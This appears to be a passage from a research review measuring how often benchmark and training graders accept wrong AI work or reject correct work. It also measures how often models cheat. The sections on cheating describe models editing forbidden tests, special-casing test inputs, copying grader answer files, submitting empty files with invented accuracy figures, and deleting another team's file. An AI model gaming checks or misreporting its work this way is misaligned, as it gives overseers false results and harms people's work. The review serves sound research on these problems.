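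It is less certain that all 2,184 are wrong. In django-10973, the issue is a request for a new way of passing a password to a database program. The developers' version converts the password to text first, but 25 accepted patches don't. Those patches passed the original test, which used a text password, but fail the new one, which uses other types, such as a whole number. The request as Yu, Cao and colleagues summarise it doesn't mention such passwords, so a maintainer could reasonably see the missing conversion as either a bug or a matter of taste. The researchers also sorted 100 of the rejected patches by type of error, and found faulty logic in 47 and incomplete fixes in 35. They had no category for correct patches, so we can't tell from this sample how many were wrongly rejected.

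METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 patches by AI models, 265 of which had passed the tests. The maintainers, who decide which patches to merge, were not told who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and would have merged only 68% of these. After adjusting for this strictness, METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

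Some of the rejected patches failed to fix the issue or broke other code, but others were only verbose or ignored the project's style. A patch rejected only for verbosity or style is a false positive if the designers want code that a project would merge, but not if they just want the issue fixed. The models also had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review.

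METR's maintainers also reviewed 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that had failed the tests, and found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one issue. One in 27 is statistically compatible with any true rate up to about 19%, so the apparent conflict with OpenAI's audit may be due to the small sample.

### Searching for wrong patches on purpose

The patches in these studies came from systems that were trying to solve the tasks. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, instead asked Claude Sonnet 4 for wrong patches that would still pass the tests, which is closer to what happens if a policy learns to exploit its tests. At least one such patch passed on 14 of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified (29%). The model succeeded on 9 tasks at the first attempt and on 5 more in two further rounds, in which it could study its earlier failures.

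All 49 tasks came from two of the twelve projects, astropy and django, so the rate for the full benchmark could be quite different. For these tasks, 29% is a minimum, because a stronger model or more attempts might raise it. Rajan also found wrong patches that passed the tests on 4 of 16 tasks from R2E-Gym, a collection built for training, with a single attempt at each task.

Ordinary models may never use an exploit that exists, so Rajan checked whether they do better on the weak tasks by comparing the results of 134 earlier submissions to SWE-bench Verified. Among tasks that people had rated equally difficult, pass rates were 14 percentage points higher on the 14 weak tasks than on the other 35. This fits the idea that models pass weak tasks with wrong patches, but the weak tasks may also be easier in ways that the ratings missed. The paper's margin of error, about 2 points either way, is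 too small because it treats the 134 submissions as independent evidence, although they all attempted the same 49 tasks.

Revising patches to pass tests can also increase the share of passing patches that are wrong, even without any intent to exploit the tests. Wu and colleagues describe a study in which models fixed issues with the help of model-written tests. Initially, 229 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches passed those tests, but 50 of them (22%) failed the benchmark's hidden tests. After the model revised its failing patches, 251 passed the model-written tests, and 64 of those (25%) failed the hidden ones. With GPT-4o, the share rose from 33% to 36%. The increases are small and no training took place, but they are in the direction one would expect from optimising against an imperfect grader.

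### Why the rates can't be averaged

| Study | What it counted | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, SWE-bench Verified | Tasks with serious faults | 138 often-failed tasks | 59% |
| OpenAI, SWE-Bench Pro | Broken tasks | 731 tasks | 27% to 34% |
| Rajan | Tasks that a deliberately wrong patch passed | 49 tasks from two projects | 29% |
| Yu, Cao and colleagues | Accepted patches that failed stronger tests | 11,041 accepted patches | 20% |
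| Yu, Zhu and colleagues | Accepted patches that failed extra tests | 584 accepted patches on 26 weak tasks | 16% |
| Wang, Pradel and Liu | Accepted patches that failed the project's full tests | 877 accepted patches | 8% |
| METR | Accepted patches that maintainers would not merge | 265 accepted patches | About 50%, adjusted |

The first three rows give shares of tasks, and the other four give shares of patches. OpenAI's figures mostly concern tests that reject correct work, and the other figures concern tests that accept wrong or unsatisfactory work. Some researchers picked tasks because models failed them, and others because the tests looked weak. They also checked correctness in different ways, from running more tests to asking a maintainer. For these reasons, Wu and colleagues, who compared 33 studies of this kind, decline to calculate an overall rate.

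The error rate for a single dataset depends on the denominator. In *SWE-ABS*, 30 systems made 15,000 attempts in total. The original tests accepted 11,041 patches and rejected 3,959, and stronger tests then rejected 2,184 of the accepted ones. If every patch rejected by either set of tests is wrong, then 15% of the original verdicts were wrong, 20% of accepted patches were wrong, and the original tests accepted 36% of wrong patches. Only the 36% is a false positive rate in the sense used for the other graders, and it depends on the assumption that the original tests never rejected a correct patch.

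OpenAI's first audit makes that assumption doubtful. If the tests for its 82 flawed tasks had rejected correct patches from all 30 systems, there would be 2,460 wrong rejections, slightly more than the 2,184 wrong acceptances. The true number for those tasks is surely lower, because some systems passed them and others wrote patches that were wrong. Still, faults in a sixth of the tasks could produce about as many wrong verdicts as weak tests in half of them.

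### Repairing the tests

When a language model writes extra tests to repair a weak suite, many of them are wrong. Rajan had a model write tests for 11 tasks that needed repair and ran each test on the reference solution. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, the reference solution failed 65 (61.9%). One test required a function to decode certain symbols when its purpose is to encode them. Another imported code incorrectly and would have failed with any patch. With either test added, a task that had accepted some wrong patches would have rejected every correct one.

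A model judge that read the tests without running them missed these faults and approved repairs to 10 of the 11 tasks. When Rajan discarded every test that failed on the reference solution, only 3 of those repairs still succeeded. Letting the model try again after each failure raised the number to 9.

Running new tests on the reference solution takes little effort, but it can't reveal a test that the reference passes and other correct solutions fail, like the one in pylint-4551. Yu, Cao and colleagues had models look for over-specific tests and rewrite them, but when they then inspected the results for all 500 tasks by hand, they still found such tests in 53.

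## How often are agent tasks broken, impossible or misgraded?

A mathematics problem needs only a question and an answer key. An agent task, in which a model takes many steps with tools such as a command line or a web browser, also needs a running environment with the right files, programs and services. The task's author usually supplies a reference solution to show that the task can be solved. After the model finishes, a script grades the result by checking the final state, such as a saved file or a changed database record. A fault in any of these parts can make the task impossible or the grade wrong.

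A fault in the task setup can look like a lack of ability. *CoTrace* (2026) describes training runs on command-line tasks in which every episode scored zero. Allowing longer responses didn't help. The software had dropped the part of the prompt that explains how to submit an answer, so the agent never submitted one. Rewards appeared once the researchers restored the instructions and corrected the agent's working folder.

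### Kinds of defect

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts defects by whether the fault lies in the instruction, the environment, the reference solution or the evaluation. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer list, which separates weak checkers from ones that contradict the instruction and adds a category for leaked answers. The table combines the two lists.

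| Defect | Example | Usual effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty instruction | The instruction names one data file, but the reference solution uses another | Correct work fails | Tu and colleagues |
| Faulty environment | The checker needs a program that the setup never creates | Every attempt fails | Yao and colleagues |
| Faulty reference solution | A reference analysis of gene data drops two samples without any instruction to do so | Correct work fails | Tu and colleagues |
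| Checker too strict | The instruction gives a web server's full address, but the checker accepts only the port number | Correct work fails | Yao and colleagues |
| Checker too weak | The agent must write a script that generates a report, but the checker reads the report and never runs the script | Unfinished work passes | Yao and colleagues |
| Leaked answer | A file open to the agent lists the events that it should find by analysing a video and network traffic | Copied work passes | Yao and colleagues |

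One task can have several of these defects, so counts for a single type of defect are less reliable than totals. Yao and colleagues had GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 separately classify 120 tasks. The two models agreed on whether a task was defective for 83% of the tasks, but chose the same label, out of eight, for only 22.5%.

### Tasks that no agent solved

Terminal-Bench tests agents that work in a command line. In *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026) studied the development records for its third version, which cover 639 scored tasks and 28,801 runs. There were 125 tasks that no agent had honestly passed. The researchers put each of these through the checks below, in order, and gave it the first label that fitted.

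| Label | Rule | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Broken reference solution | The author's own solution fails | 14 |
| Limited by infrastructure | Technical faults caused at least half of the failures | 8 |
| Passable only by exploit | Clear evidence shows that an agent can pass by defeating the check | 4 |
| Candidate for real difficulty | Every recorded run of the reference solution passes | 78 |
| Undecided | The evidence doesn't settle the matter | 21 |

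At least 26 of the 125 tasks (21%) therefore had a fault that could explain the result. If all the undecided tasks were also faulty, the total would be 47 (38%). On one task, all 18 attempts ended in a technical failure before the agent had done any substantial work. Its pass rate was 0%, the same as for another task where the reference solution works and agents typically wrote about 275,000 tokens before failing.

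The labels could be wrong in either direction. A reference solution may fail because it is wrong, even though the task is valid. Conversely, 53 of the 78 candidates had only one run of the reference solution, and even repeated passes wouldn't show that the checker accepts other correct solutions. The count of four exploitable tasks is probably too low, because the researchers counted a task only if a surviving file or other artifact proved the exploit. These four matter most for training, since any reward on them would go to wrong work.

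### Failed attempts on the web and the desktop

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined public records, including screenshots, of 150 individual attempts that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two language models judged all 150, and two groups of people judged 104, including every case on which the models disagreed. The agent had really failed in 122 cases. In 16 (10.7%) it had done the task and the checker was wrong, in 7 (4.7%) the task was broken, and 5 remained unclear.

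The faults differed by benchmark. WebArena, which tests agents on copies of websites, rejected correct work in 5 of 23 cases. One agent failed even though it correctly listed the five single-book recommendations among the top ten posts on a forum. AssistantBench uses the live web, and 5 of its 23 failures came from obstacles such as search engines that did not work and tests meant to block bots. One task in OSWorld, which tests desktop work, required the battery level of a virtual machine that has no battery. The audit found no wrong verdicts among 24 failures on WorkArena, which checks records in business software, but a sample that small is compatible with an error rate of up to 14%.

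Because Dong and colleagues examined only failures, they could find false negatives but no false positives. The 10.7% is a share of rejected attempts, so it isn't the false negative rate, which is the share of correct attempts that are rejected. Suppose all accepted attempts are correct, along with 10.7% of rejected ones. If the checkers accept 40 attempts out of 100, they have rejected about 6 of 46 correct attempts, or 14%. If they accept only 10, they have rejected about 10 of 20 correct attempts, or half. The same audit result would therefore imply a much higher false negative rate for a weak policy than for a strong one.

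Tasks that depend on live websites also break as the sites change. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 tasks in OSWorld's Chrome browser section had broken this way by 2025, which lowered one leading agent's measured score by 28 percentage points.

### Passing without doing the work

Zhu and colleagues applied a checklist to ten popular agent benchmarks and found faulty tasks in seven and faulty grading in seven. On τ-bench, a customer service test, an agent that did nothing passed 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35% of the airline tasks. The checker compares the final database with the expected one, so it can't distinguish an agent that refuses a request for good reason from one that does nothing.

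An agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, without solving any of them, because it could overwrite the tests. This is a flaw in the grader and doesn't show how often models exploit it. KernelBench tests code for graphics processors on random numbers, but always in arrays of the same shape and memory layout. When Zhu and colleagues also varied the shape and layout in tests of programs written by an AI system, the share of correct programs was 31 percentage points lower than reported.

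Checkers for office work can pass a document whose most important number is wrong. Scale AI, which produces training tasks and was promoting its own grading method, tested this in *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026). The company had coding models write 603 checkers, all of which gave the reference solution full marks. In 38 office tasks, it then changed the most important number in the finished document. None of the 38 checkers failed the altered document. Twenty-five gave it full marks, and the other 13 took off between 0.4% and 10.7%, because the wrong number was only one item in a weighted average.

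This experiment measures sensitivity to one planted error, so it doesn't give the false positive rate on a policy's own work. Scale says it tries a defective document on each checker before release, so the result describes machine-written checkers before that screening. The experiment does show that the usual control, confirming that a reference solution passes, proves little, because it rules out some overly strict checkers but doesn't detect weak ones.

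Model judges had different faults in the same tasks. Scale's judge scored three identical copies of one output 0, 0.125 and 0.175. It also gave a perfect financial memo only 0.5 because the software that fed it the memo had left out the charts. With the charts included, the score rose to 0.98.

### Audits of whole collections

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) is the widest audit so far. It used Claude Opus 4.7 to read the files of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, without running the tasks. The model flagged a major issue in 25.7% of all tasks and in 20.6% of the 3,337 that involve agents or tool use. People checked 56 of its reports of major issues in well-known benchmarks and judged 73% fully right and another 18% partly right. If the 73% figure also held for agent tasks, about 15% of them would have a major issue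 that human checkers would fully confirm.

The automated auditor also misses faults, which raises the estimate again. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had independently proposed repairs to 22 of its 89 tasks. Four tasks needed only routine adjustments, and the other 18 (20% of the benchmark) had 21 faults between them. An audit with access to records of agents' attempts found 14 of the 21.

Tu and colleagues audited science benchmarks, where a checker often encodes one expert's choices. ScienceAgentBench has 102 data-analysis tasks, which its creators and nine specialists had already reviewed. The audit found 12 more defects, which the creators confirmed. In BIXBench, a test of biological data analysis, experts reviewed 50 tasks and revised 17 (34%). Some of those revisions may have been unnecessary. In one, the experts added a format rule although the judge already accepted both formats.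 Five language models together found 20 of the 24 faults behind the revisions, for less than $15.

Language models also build agent tasks, and many of their drafts are bad. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes new tasks, checks that the reference solution passes and that doing nothing fails, and then has a second model review the result. In 1,451 rounds of building, 349 drafts failed those two checks, and the reviewer rejected another 638 that had passed. The problem the reviewer flagged most often, in 565 rounds, was a shortcut that earned the reward without the intended work.

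Faults remained after this screening. Huang and colleagues inspected 20 finished environments by hand and found a wrong expected value in one (5%). Six (30%) had either a wrong value or an ambiguous output format, as when a check required exact spacing that the instruction never specified. Because the sample was small, the true share with either fault could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%.

### Why the hardest tasks are often broken

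Impossible tasks collect among the tasks that nobody solves. If $b$ is the share of tasks that are impossible, and $h$ is the share of valid tasks that defeat every agent, then the impossible share of the unsolved tasks is

$$\frac{b}{b + (1-b)\,h}$$

As agents improve, impossible tasks make up a larger share of the tasks they still fail. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 tasks are impossible and that current agents all fail on 20% of the valid ones. That leaves 280 unsolved tasks, of which 36% are impossible. If better agents cut the 20% to 5%, 145 tasks remain unsolved, of which 69% are impossible. This effect may partly explain why OpenAI found serious faults in 59% of the SWE-bench tasks that its model often failed.

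Terminal-Bench 3 reviewers rejected 555 proposed tasks. Agents passed 64% of attempts on average at tasks rejected as too easy, but only 17% at ambiguous tasks and 18% at broken or unstable ones. Success rates alone therefore can't separate hard tasks from bad ones, and a builder who keeps whatever current models fail will also keep many defective tasks.

Training pipelines often filter out tasks on which every attempt fails, which removes impossible tasks along with some that are merely hard. GRPO provides no learning signal when every response to a task fails, and the training method in *CoTrace* drops such groups of responses. Yao and colleagues removed every task that GPT-5.4 failed twice, which reduced a collection of about 5,200 apparently sound tasks to about 3,500.

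Filtering by difficulty is much less effective at removing tasks with weak checkers. Terminal-Bench reviewers rejected some proposed tasks because an agent could trick the checker. Those tasks had an average pass rate of 41%, so they would look like good training material if judged by success rate alone. The filter also keeps an impossible task once a single attempt exploits its weak checker, because the task then looks like a difficult one that the policy is starting to solve. Filtering by difficulty can therefore lower the share of invalid tasks while raising the share of false positives among the remaining rewards.

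### What training environments look like

Benchmarks for finished models get expert review and public criticism. Collections made for training are larger, and models write many of them. Yao and colleagues had GPT-5.4 read the instructions, setup and checkers in three open training collections of command-line tasks.

| Collection | No defect found | Checker too weak |
|---|---|---|
| TMax | 35.8% | 40.4% |
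| TermiGen | 10.1% | 51.4% |
| TerminalTraj | 3.3% | 67.2% |

These figures are far worse than the 20.6% for agent benchmarks, but the standards differ. Yao and colleagues counted a checker as too weak if, for instance, it wouldn't detect that a program was in the wrong programming language, a flaw that a policy may never exploit. Their second model confirmed 94 of 105 defective labels but only 6 of 15 clean ones, so the rubric's strictness doesn't seem to be peculiar to one model. Rajan reports that an audit in which agents actively tried to cheat found a lower rate, with 323 of 1,968 command-line tasks (16%) hackable. Those were different tasks, so the gap between 16% and 40% doesn't cleanly measure how many weak checkers are exploitable in practice.

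In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed record from a real training run. Their company, General Reasoning, trained a model on 147 environments, each of which can contain many tasks, and audited the model's attempts every one to three days. During the run it made 305 fixes to the code of 114 environments. Sixty of these environments had leaked part of the reference answer to the model, often through feedback or error messages, and 34 had misgraded work or contained broken tasks. General Reasoning develops software for training environments, so it has an interest in showing that they need this work.

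Those numbers count environments with at least one fix, whether one task was bad or thousands were. For one coding collection, Zarov and colleagues also counted the tasks in which the finished solution had been left where the agent could find it, which were 519 of 2,698 (19%). In another environment, a program that printed an error message for every input earned 75% of the best honest score. The researchers had audited the environments before training, but they discovered many kinds of fault only by looking at the model's attempts. Some repairs also introduced new faults, such as security checks that blocked honest work.

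*ScienceIDE* (2026) classed 1,705 of the 1,858 tasks (92%) in its own set of 25 science environments as effective. But it hadn't verified the minimum score for 322 tasks, so some of those may reward worthless work. The task files also listed agents as having no internet access when 19 setup scripts had turned it on, which an audit of the task files alone would have missed.

Leading laboratories both build and buy environments, and none appears to have published a defect rate for its own collection. The closest thing is a complaint from the customer's side, *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, in which Auriel W draws on experience of reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models. In one example, a simulated sales database returns old records when it is busy, so the agent makes a sensible decision on wrong information, loses reward, and learns to avoid the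 correct procedure. Auriel W's rule of thumb, which is not a measured defect rate, is that developers should repair the environment first if it causes more than 5% of episodes to fail.

Public audits are therefore an uncertain guide to private training. Laboratories can inspect far more attempts than a benchmark's maintainers can, and they can refuse to buy defective tasks, which should make their environments better. But they also need far more tasks, and Epoch AI's interviews suggest that quality is hard to maintain as the number grows. A private collection with fewer than 5% defective tasks would still be cleaner than most of the public ones above. Its remaining defects are likely to be weak checkers, because these produce rewards that look like progress, whereas an impossible task is easy to spot when every attempt scores zero.

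## In what share of training episodes do the verdict and the intended outcome come apart?

No leading laboratory appears to have published this share for its own training runs. The most complete public measurement comes from a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on short Python tasks. In 8.8% of its episodes, the model was rewarded for a program that failed stronger tests, but only about half of those programs were actually wrong. Audits of tasks alone can't measure this share, because a weak test suite has no effect until the policy writes a wrong program that passes it.

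### From defective tasks to divergent episodes

The following numbers are made up to illustrate the calculation. Suppose that 25% of test suites are weak, that 40% of responses are wrong whichever suite grades them, and that 30% of the wrong responses graded by a weak suite pass. The share of episodes that are false positives is then

$$0.25 \times 0.40 \times 0.30 = 0.03$$

If the tests also accept every correct response, they reward 63% of all responses, and about 5% of the rewarded responses are wrong. So defects in one task out of four produce false positives in one episode out of 33.

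The share of episodes that are false positives depends on the policy, even with the same test suites. If the policy is wrong 90% of the time, 6.75% of episodes are false positives and 40% of rewarded responses are wrong. If the policy is wrong 10% of the time, both figures are below 1%.

If the tests in the original example also reject 5% of correct responses, these false negatives add another 3% of episodes, doubling the share of divergent episodes to 6%. The calculation also assumes that weak test suites are no more common on hard tasks than on easy ones. If they are more common on hard tasks, more wrong responses are graded by a weak suite, and the share is higher.

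### What GRPO does with a lucky pass

GRPO weights episodes unequally. In a group of eight responses to a task that the policy can't solve, a lone false positive gets an advantage of $\sqrt{7}$, or about 2.65. If the group also had four correct responses, the same false positive would get only 0.77. Counting the episodes in which the verdict differs from the intended outcome therefore understates the influence of false positives on tasks that the policy can't solve.

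A model learns nothing from an impossible task unless a response passes anyway, and the chance of that grows with the number of responses in the group. If each response has a 1% chance of passing, 8% of groups of eight will contain at least one pass. If the chance is 5%, 34% will.

### A measured case

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, by Chuyifei Zhang, examines how weak tests affect the model trained with them. In the main experiment, Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B with GRPO on 250 tasks from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. Five runs used MBPP's original tests as the grader, and five used only the much larger set of extra tests from MBPP+. Each run lasted 400 steps, and everything else was the same, including the tasks, the random seeds and the amount of computation. Zhang then scored all the trained models with extra tests on 292 tasks that they hadn't trained on. Zhang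 had fixed the main analysis in advance.

Before training, Zhang had the untrained model write 16 programs for each task. On 77 of the 250 tasks (31%), at least one program passed the original tests and failed the extra ones. During training with the original tests, such programs made up 8.82% of all episodes and about 15% of rewarded ones. (The paper calls the 8.82% a share of rewarded episodes in one place, but its pass rates add up only if it is a share of all episodes.)

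The 18 worst tasks produced about half of these false positives. False positives made up 45.9% of rewarded programs on the 77 weak tasks and 2.1% on the rest. Training also exposed weak tests on 74 tasks where the first 16 programs had revealed none, which raises the share of weak tasks from 31% to about 60%. An auditor could therefore have reported either share of tasks as defective, while the share of episodes with false positives stayed at 8.8%.

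The original tests seem to have rejected few correct programs. In the runs graded by the extra tests, across this model and two others, 1.25% of rewarded programs would have failed the original tests.

Failing an extra test doesn't prove that a program is wrong, so Zhang examined all 2,821 apparent false positives under written rules. Only 47.57% were wrong. The others had failed because an extra test rejected correct code, used an input that the task rules out, required a particular convention, or ran into a time or memory limit. An earlier version of the rules had put the share at 69%, but it fell as Zhang identified more faults of this kind. Based on the 47.57% figure, wrong programs earned a reward in about 4.2% of episodes (margin of error 3.2% to 5.3%) and made up about 7% of rewarded programs.

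In 11.9% of the groups with at least one pass, every pass was a false positive, so only programs that fail the extra tests received positive advantage.

The effect on the trained model was small. Runs graded by the original tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward than runs graded by the extra tests, but scored only 0.20 points lower on the held-out tasks. The true gap is unlikely to exceed 0.75 points. That limit is still fairly loose because training raised scores on those tasks by only about 2 points in total, so the experiment can't rule out that weak tests prevented a third of the model's possible improvement.

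False positives also didn't become more common during training. They made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of the run and 15.2% in the last, a difference well within chance. Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models, then trained those for 800 steps, and again found no increase, although for one of them the experiment would probably have missed a rise of four percentage points. The untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs. All 55 programs in the largest cluster of wrong programs were different, and a search for signs of deliberate hacking found none. The weak tests seem to have rewarded mistakes that the models were already making.

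These errors recur whenever the same wrong program appears. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* injected errors that changed each time the policy attempted a task, so the policy had much less chance to learn from them. Zhang's result is therefore reassuring, because it covers a kind of error that could have done more harm. But the tasks were short, the models were small, and the wrong programs that passed were honest attempts at the task. A stronger model with tools can look for ways to pass without solving the task.

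### How often models cheat when they can

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured cheating with tasks that have no honest solution. They had a language model change the tests in SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, so that the tests contradicted the instructions. In one version, a single test expects the wrong result, and in the other, two tests expect different results for the same input. The researchers told the models being evaluated to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so every pass involved cheating.

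GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one wrong test and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On LiveCodeBench tasks with one wrong test, it passed only 2.9%. Some models edited the tests despite being told not to. Others wrote code that checked for the test input or returned an object that counts as equal to anything.

Even the 2.9% could matter in training. If every attempt had that chance of passing, about one in five groups of eight attempts would contain a pass, usually just one, with an advantage of 2.65. With a 54% chance, nearly every group would contain several passes. Tasks that provide no training signal when the tests are secure would then reward only cheating.

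The rates varied greatly with the setup. A strict instruction to stop and report faulty tests lowered GPT-5's cheating rate on contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks from 92% to 1%. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, the option to flag a task for a human lowered its cheating rate from 54% to 9%, and hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. Across six leading models, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, compared with 94% of agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted.

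Most training tasks can be solved honestly, so cheating on them is only a shortcut. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models such tasks, including finding certain records in a large log file. In one run, OpenAI's o3 found a file of precomputed answers meant for the grader and copied them. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that checks submissions, saw that it never loads the required trained model, and submitted an empty file in its place, along with invented accuracy figures. Thaman also made versions of the tasks that took more work to solve honestly but offered the same shortcuts.

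The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published in December 2026 by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety, covers more recent models. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the highest rate.

| Test | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Thaman, standard tasks | 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5) | 13.9% (DeepSeek-R1-Zero) |
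| Thaman, harder versions | 1.2% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 22.3% (DeepSeek-R1-Zero) |
| Gray Swan | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |

These are not false positive rates, because Thaman counted a run as an exploit even if its answer was correct. Gray Swan also counts harmful shortcuts that have little to do with a score. For example, Faisal describes an agent that was supposed to free up space and deleted a large file another team was using.

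Cybersecurity tests give similar rates. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counted runs in which a model left the permitted scope or broke an explicit rule. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports rates for four models, from 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, over 475 runs each. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats such figures as lower bounds, because the language model that reviewed the runs may have missed some cases. The rates also include failed attempts, which earn no reward.

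*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) comes closest to measuring the quantity that matters for training. Across 22 models and 23 cybersecurity tasks, 41.5% of attempts passed, but only 26.1% passed without cheating. So 15.4% of all attempts, and 37.1% of passes, were false positives. NIST had earlier found cheating in 0.3% of all its Cybench logs, about one-fiftieth of the comparable 15.4% figure.

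Multiplying a cheating rate by the share of tasks where cheating can succeed gives a share of episodes. The audit of command-line tasks mentioned earlier found that 16% were hackable. If a policy cheated on those at Gray Swan's lowest rate, about 0.1% of episodes would be false positives of this kind, and at the highest rate 10% would be. These results are only illustrative, since the two figures come from different tasks, but they suggest that how often models cheat is much more uncertain than how many tasks are defective.

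The rate in one test is also a poor predictor of the rate in another. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which planted flaws in 21 text games, found that a model's cheating in one setting didn't predict its cheating in another, partly because some flaws were much easier to find than others.

### Why the rate changes as the policy improves

A better policy makes fewer mistakes, which should reduce the number of false positives, but its remaining mistakes can be harder to detect. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge one another's solutions. One of these models, the judge mentioned earlier, caught 68% of a weaker model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers used problems that every model had answered wrongly at least once.

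The weaker models often contradicted themselves or made other visible errors. The stronger ones tended to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. Their solutions looked sound to a judge that missed that mistake.

In a made-up example with these rates, a policy is wrong on 60% of problems at the start of training and on 20% at the end. If the judge accepts 32% of wrong answers at the start and 83% at the end, false positives fall only from 19% of episodes to 17%. If the judge had still accepted only 32% of wrong answers at the end, false positives would have fallen to 6%.

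Harder problems also produce more false negatives. Zhou and colleagues found that judges often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so they reject a correct answer if their own is wrong. According to Gupta and Joshi, the study's judges rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter. Both kinds of error could therefore increase if a developer gives a policy harder problems as it improves.

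In Thaman's tests, all 13 models also cheated more often on the harder versions of tasks than on the standard ones. Successful honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls on the harder versions and 12 on the standard ones, so cheating saved more work on the harder versions. Reinforcement learning may also make models more willing to cheat. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share the same pretrained model, but V3 cheated in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, which was trained mainly with reinforcement learning, cheated in 13.9%. All of their later training differed, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

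Zhou and colleagues compared different finished models rather than one policy at different stages of training, and their judges had no answer key. Gupta and Joshi therefore treat the same drift in graders with an answer key or tests as a hypothesis. They do describe a run in which the policy's own most common answer was used as the key. The share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising. By contrast, the false positives Zhang reports stayed level for hundreds of steps. A fixed test suite's verdict doesn't depend on how polished the policy's reasoning is, which may explain part of the difference.

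If a policy learns to trigger a grading error reliably, the share of episodes in which the verdict differs from the intended outcome can rise to nearly 100%. This happened with the judges that learned to reason from a stronger judge, where every response the researchers inspected was a refusal written to win approval. An average over the whole run would hide such a rise, because the rate can stay low for hundreds of steps first.

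### Unmeasured links in frontier training

For leading models, almost every number in the calculation is missing. The laboratories haven't published the share of weak graders in their task collections, or how often their graders accept wrong responses from the policy in training. Gupta and Joshi found that nearly all published error rates come from fixed sets of responses, not from a policy in training. The training studies they surveyed rarely used policies with more than 32 billion parameters, and 44 of the 46 used a Qwen model. None of the studies measured grader errors while training agents on long tasks with tools. The record of the Avalon-M1 run, which trained an agent, gives the number of environments that needed repairs but not the number of episodes those faults affected.

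Nobody has published how often a leading model cheats during its own training, either. The cheating rates above come from finished models, and earlier versions could have cheated more if developers later trained them not to. Developers may also have closed the loopholes they saw a model use during training, in which case it would have cheated successfully less often there than in a public test with new flaws.

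Gupta and Joshi recommend that anyone who trains a policy report both error rates on that policy's responses, at the start and end of training. A laboratory could estimate these rates by regrading a random sample of episodes with a better grader. People would still need to check the cases where the two graders disagree, since the original verdict was correct in about half of the apparent false positives in Zhang's runs.

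## Do random grader errors average out?

Each wrong verdict pushes the policy the wrong way, but a training run contains thousands or millions of verdicts. If the errors are random, meaning that the chance of one depends only on whether the response is correct, they should largely cancel, and the policy should still learn to answer correctly. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rate or Fate?* with a grader that accepted 20% of wrong programs and rejected 10% of correct ones. The policy still made nearly three quarters of the progress it made with correct verdicts. Other experiments found much larger losses at similar error rates, so random errors do cancel, but often only partly.

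### Wrong labels in supervised learning

Researchers first studied this question in supervised learning, where a network learns to predict the labels of examples, such as the names of objects in photographs. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017) showed that a large network can memorise individual labelling errors. They replaced all the labels in a set of 50,000 small photographs with random ones, and their networks learned to reproduce every label, though they did no better than guessing on new photographs.

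Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, found that neural networks tend to learn patterns shared by many examples before they memorise the exceptions. When some labels are wrong, accuracy on new examples can rise at first and then fall as the network starts to memorise the errors.

With enough data, a network can learn from labels in which the right answer is only slightly more common than each wrong one. In *Deep Learning Is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks to read handwritten digits, adding 100 randomly labelled examples for each correctly labelled one. Accuracy on new digits stayed above 90%. About ten of every 100 random labels are correct by luck, so the right digit gets about 11 labels for every 10 that each wrong digit gets. This small lead is the same for every digit and style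 of handwriting, and more data makes it easier to detect.

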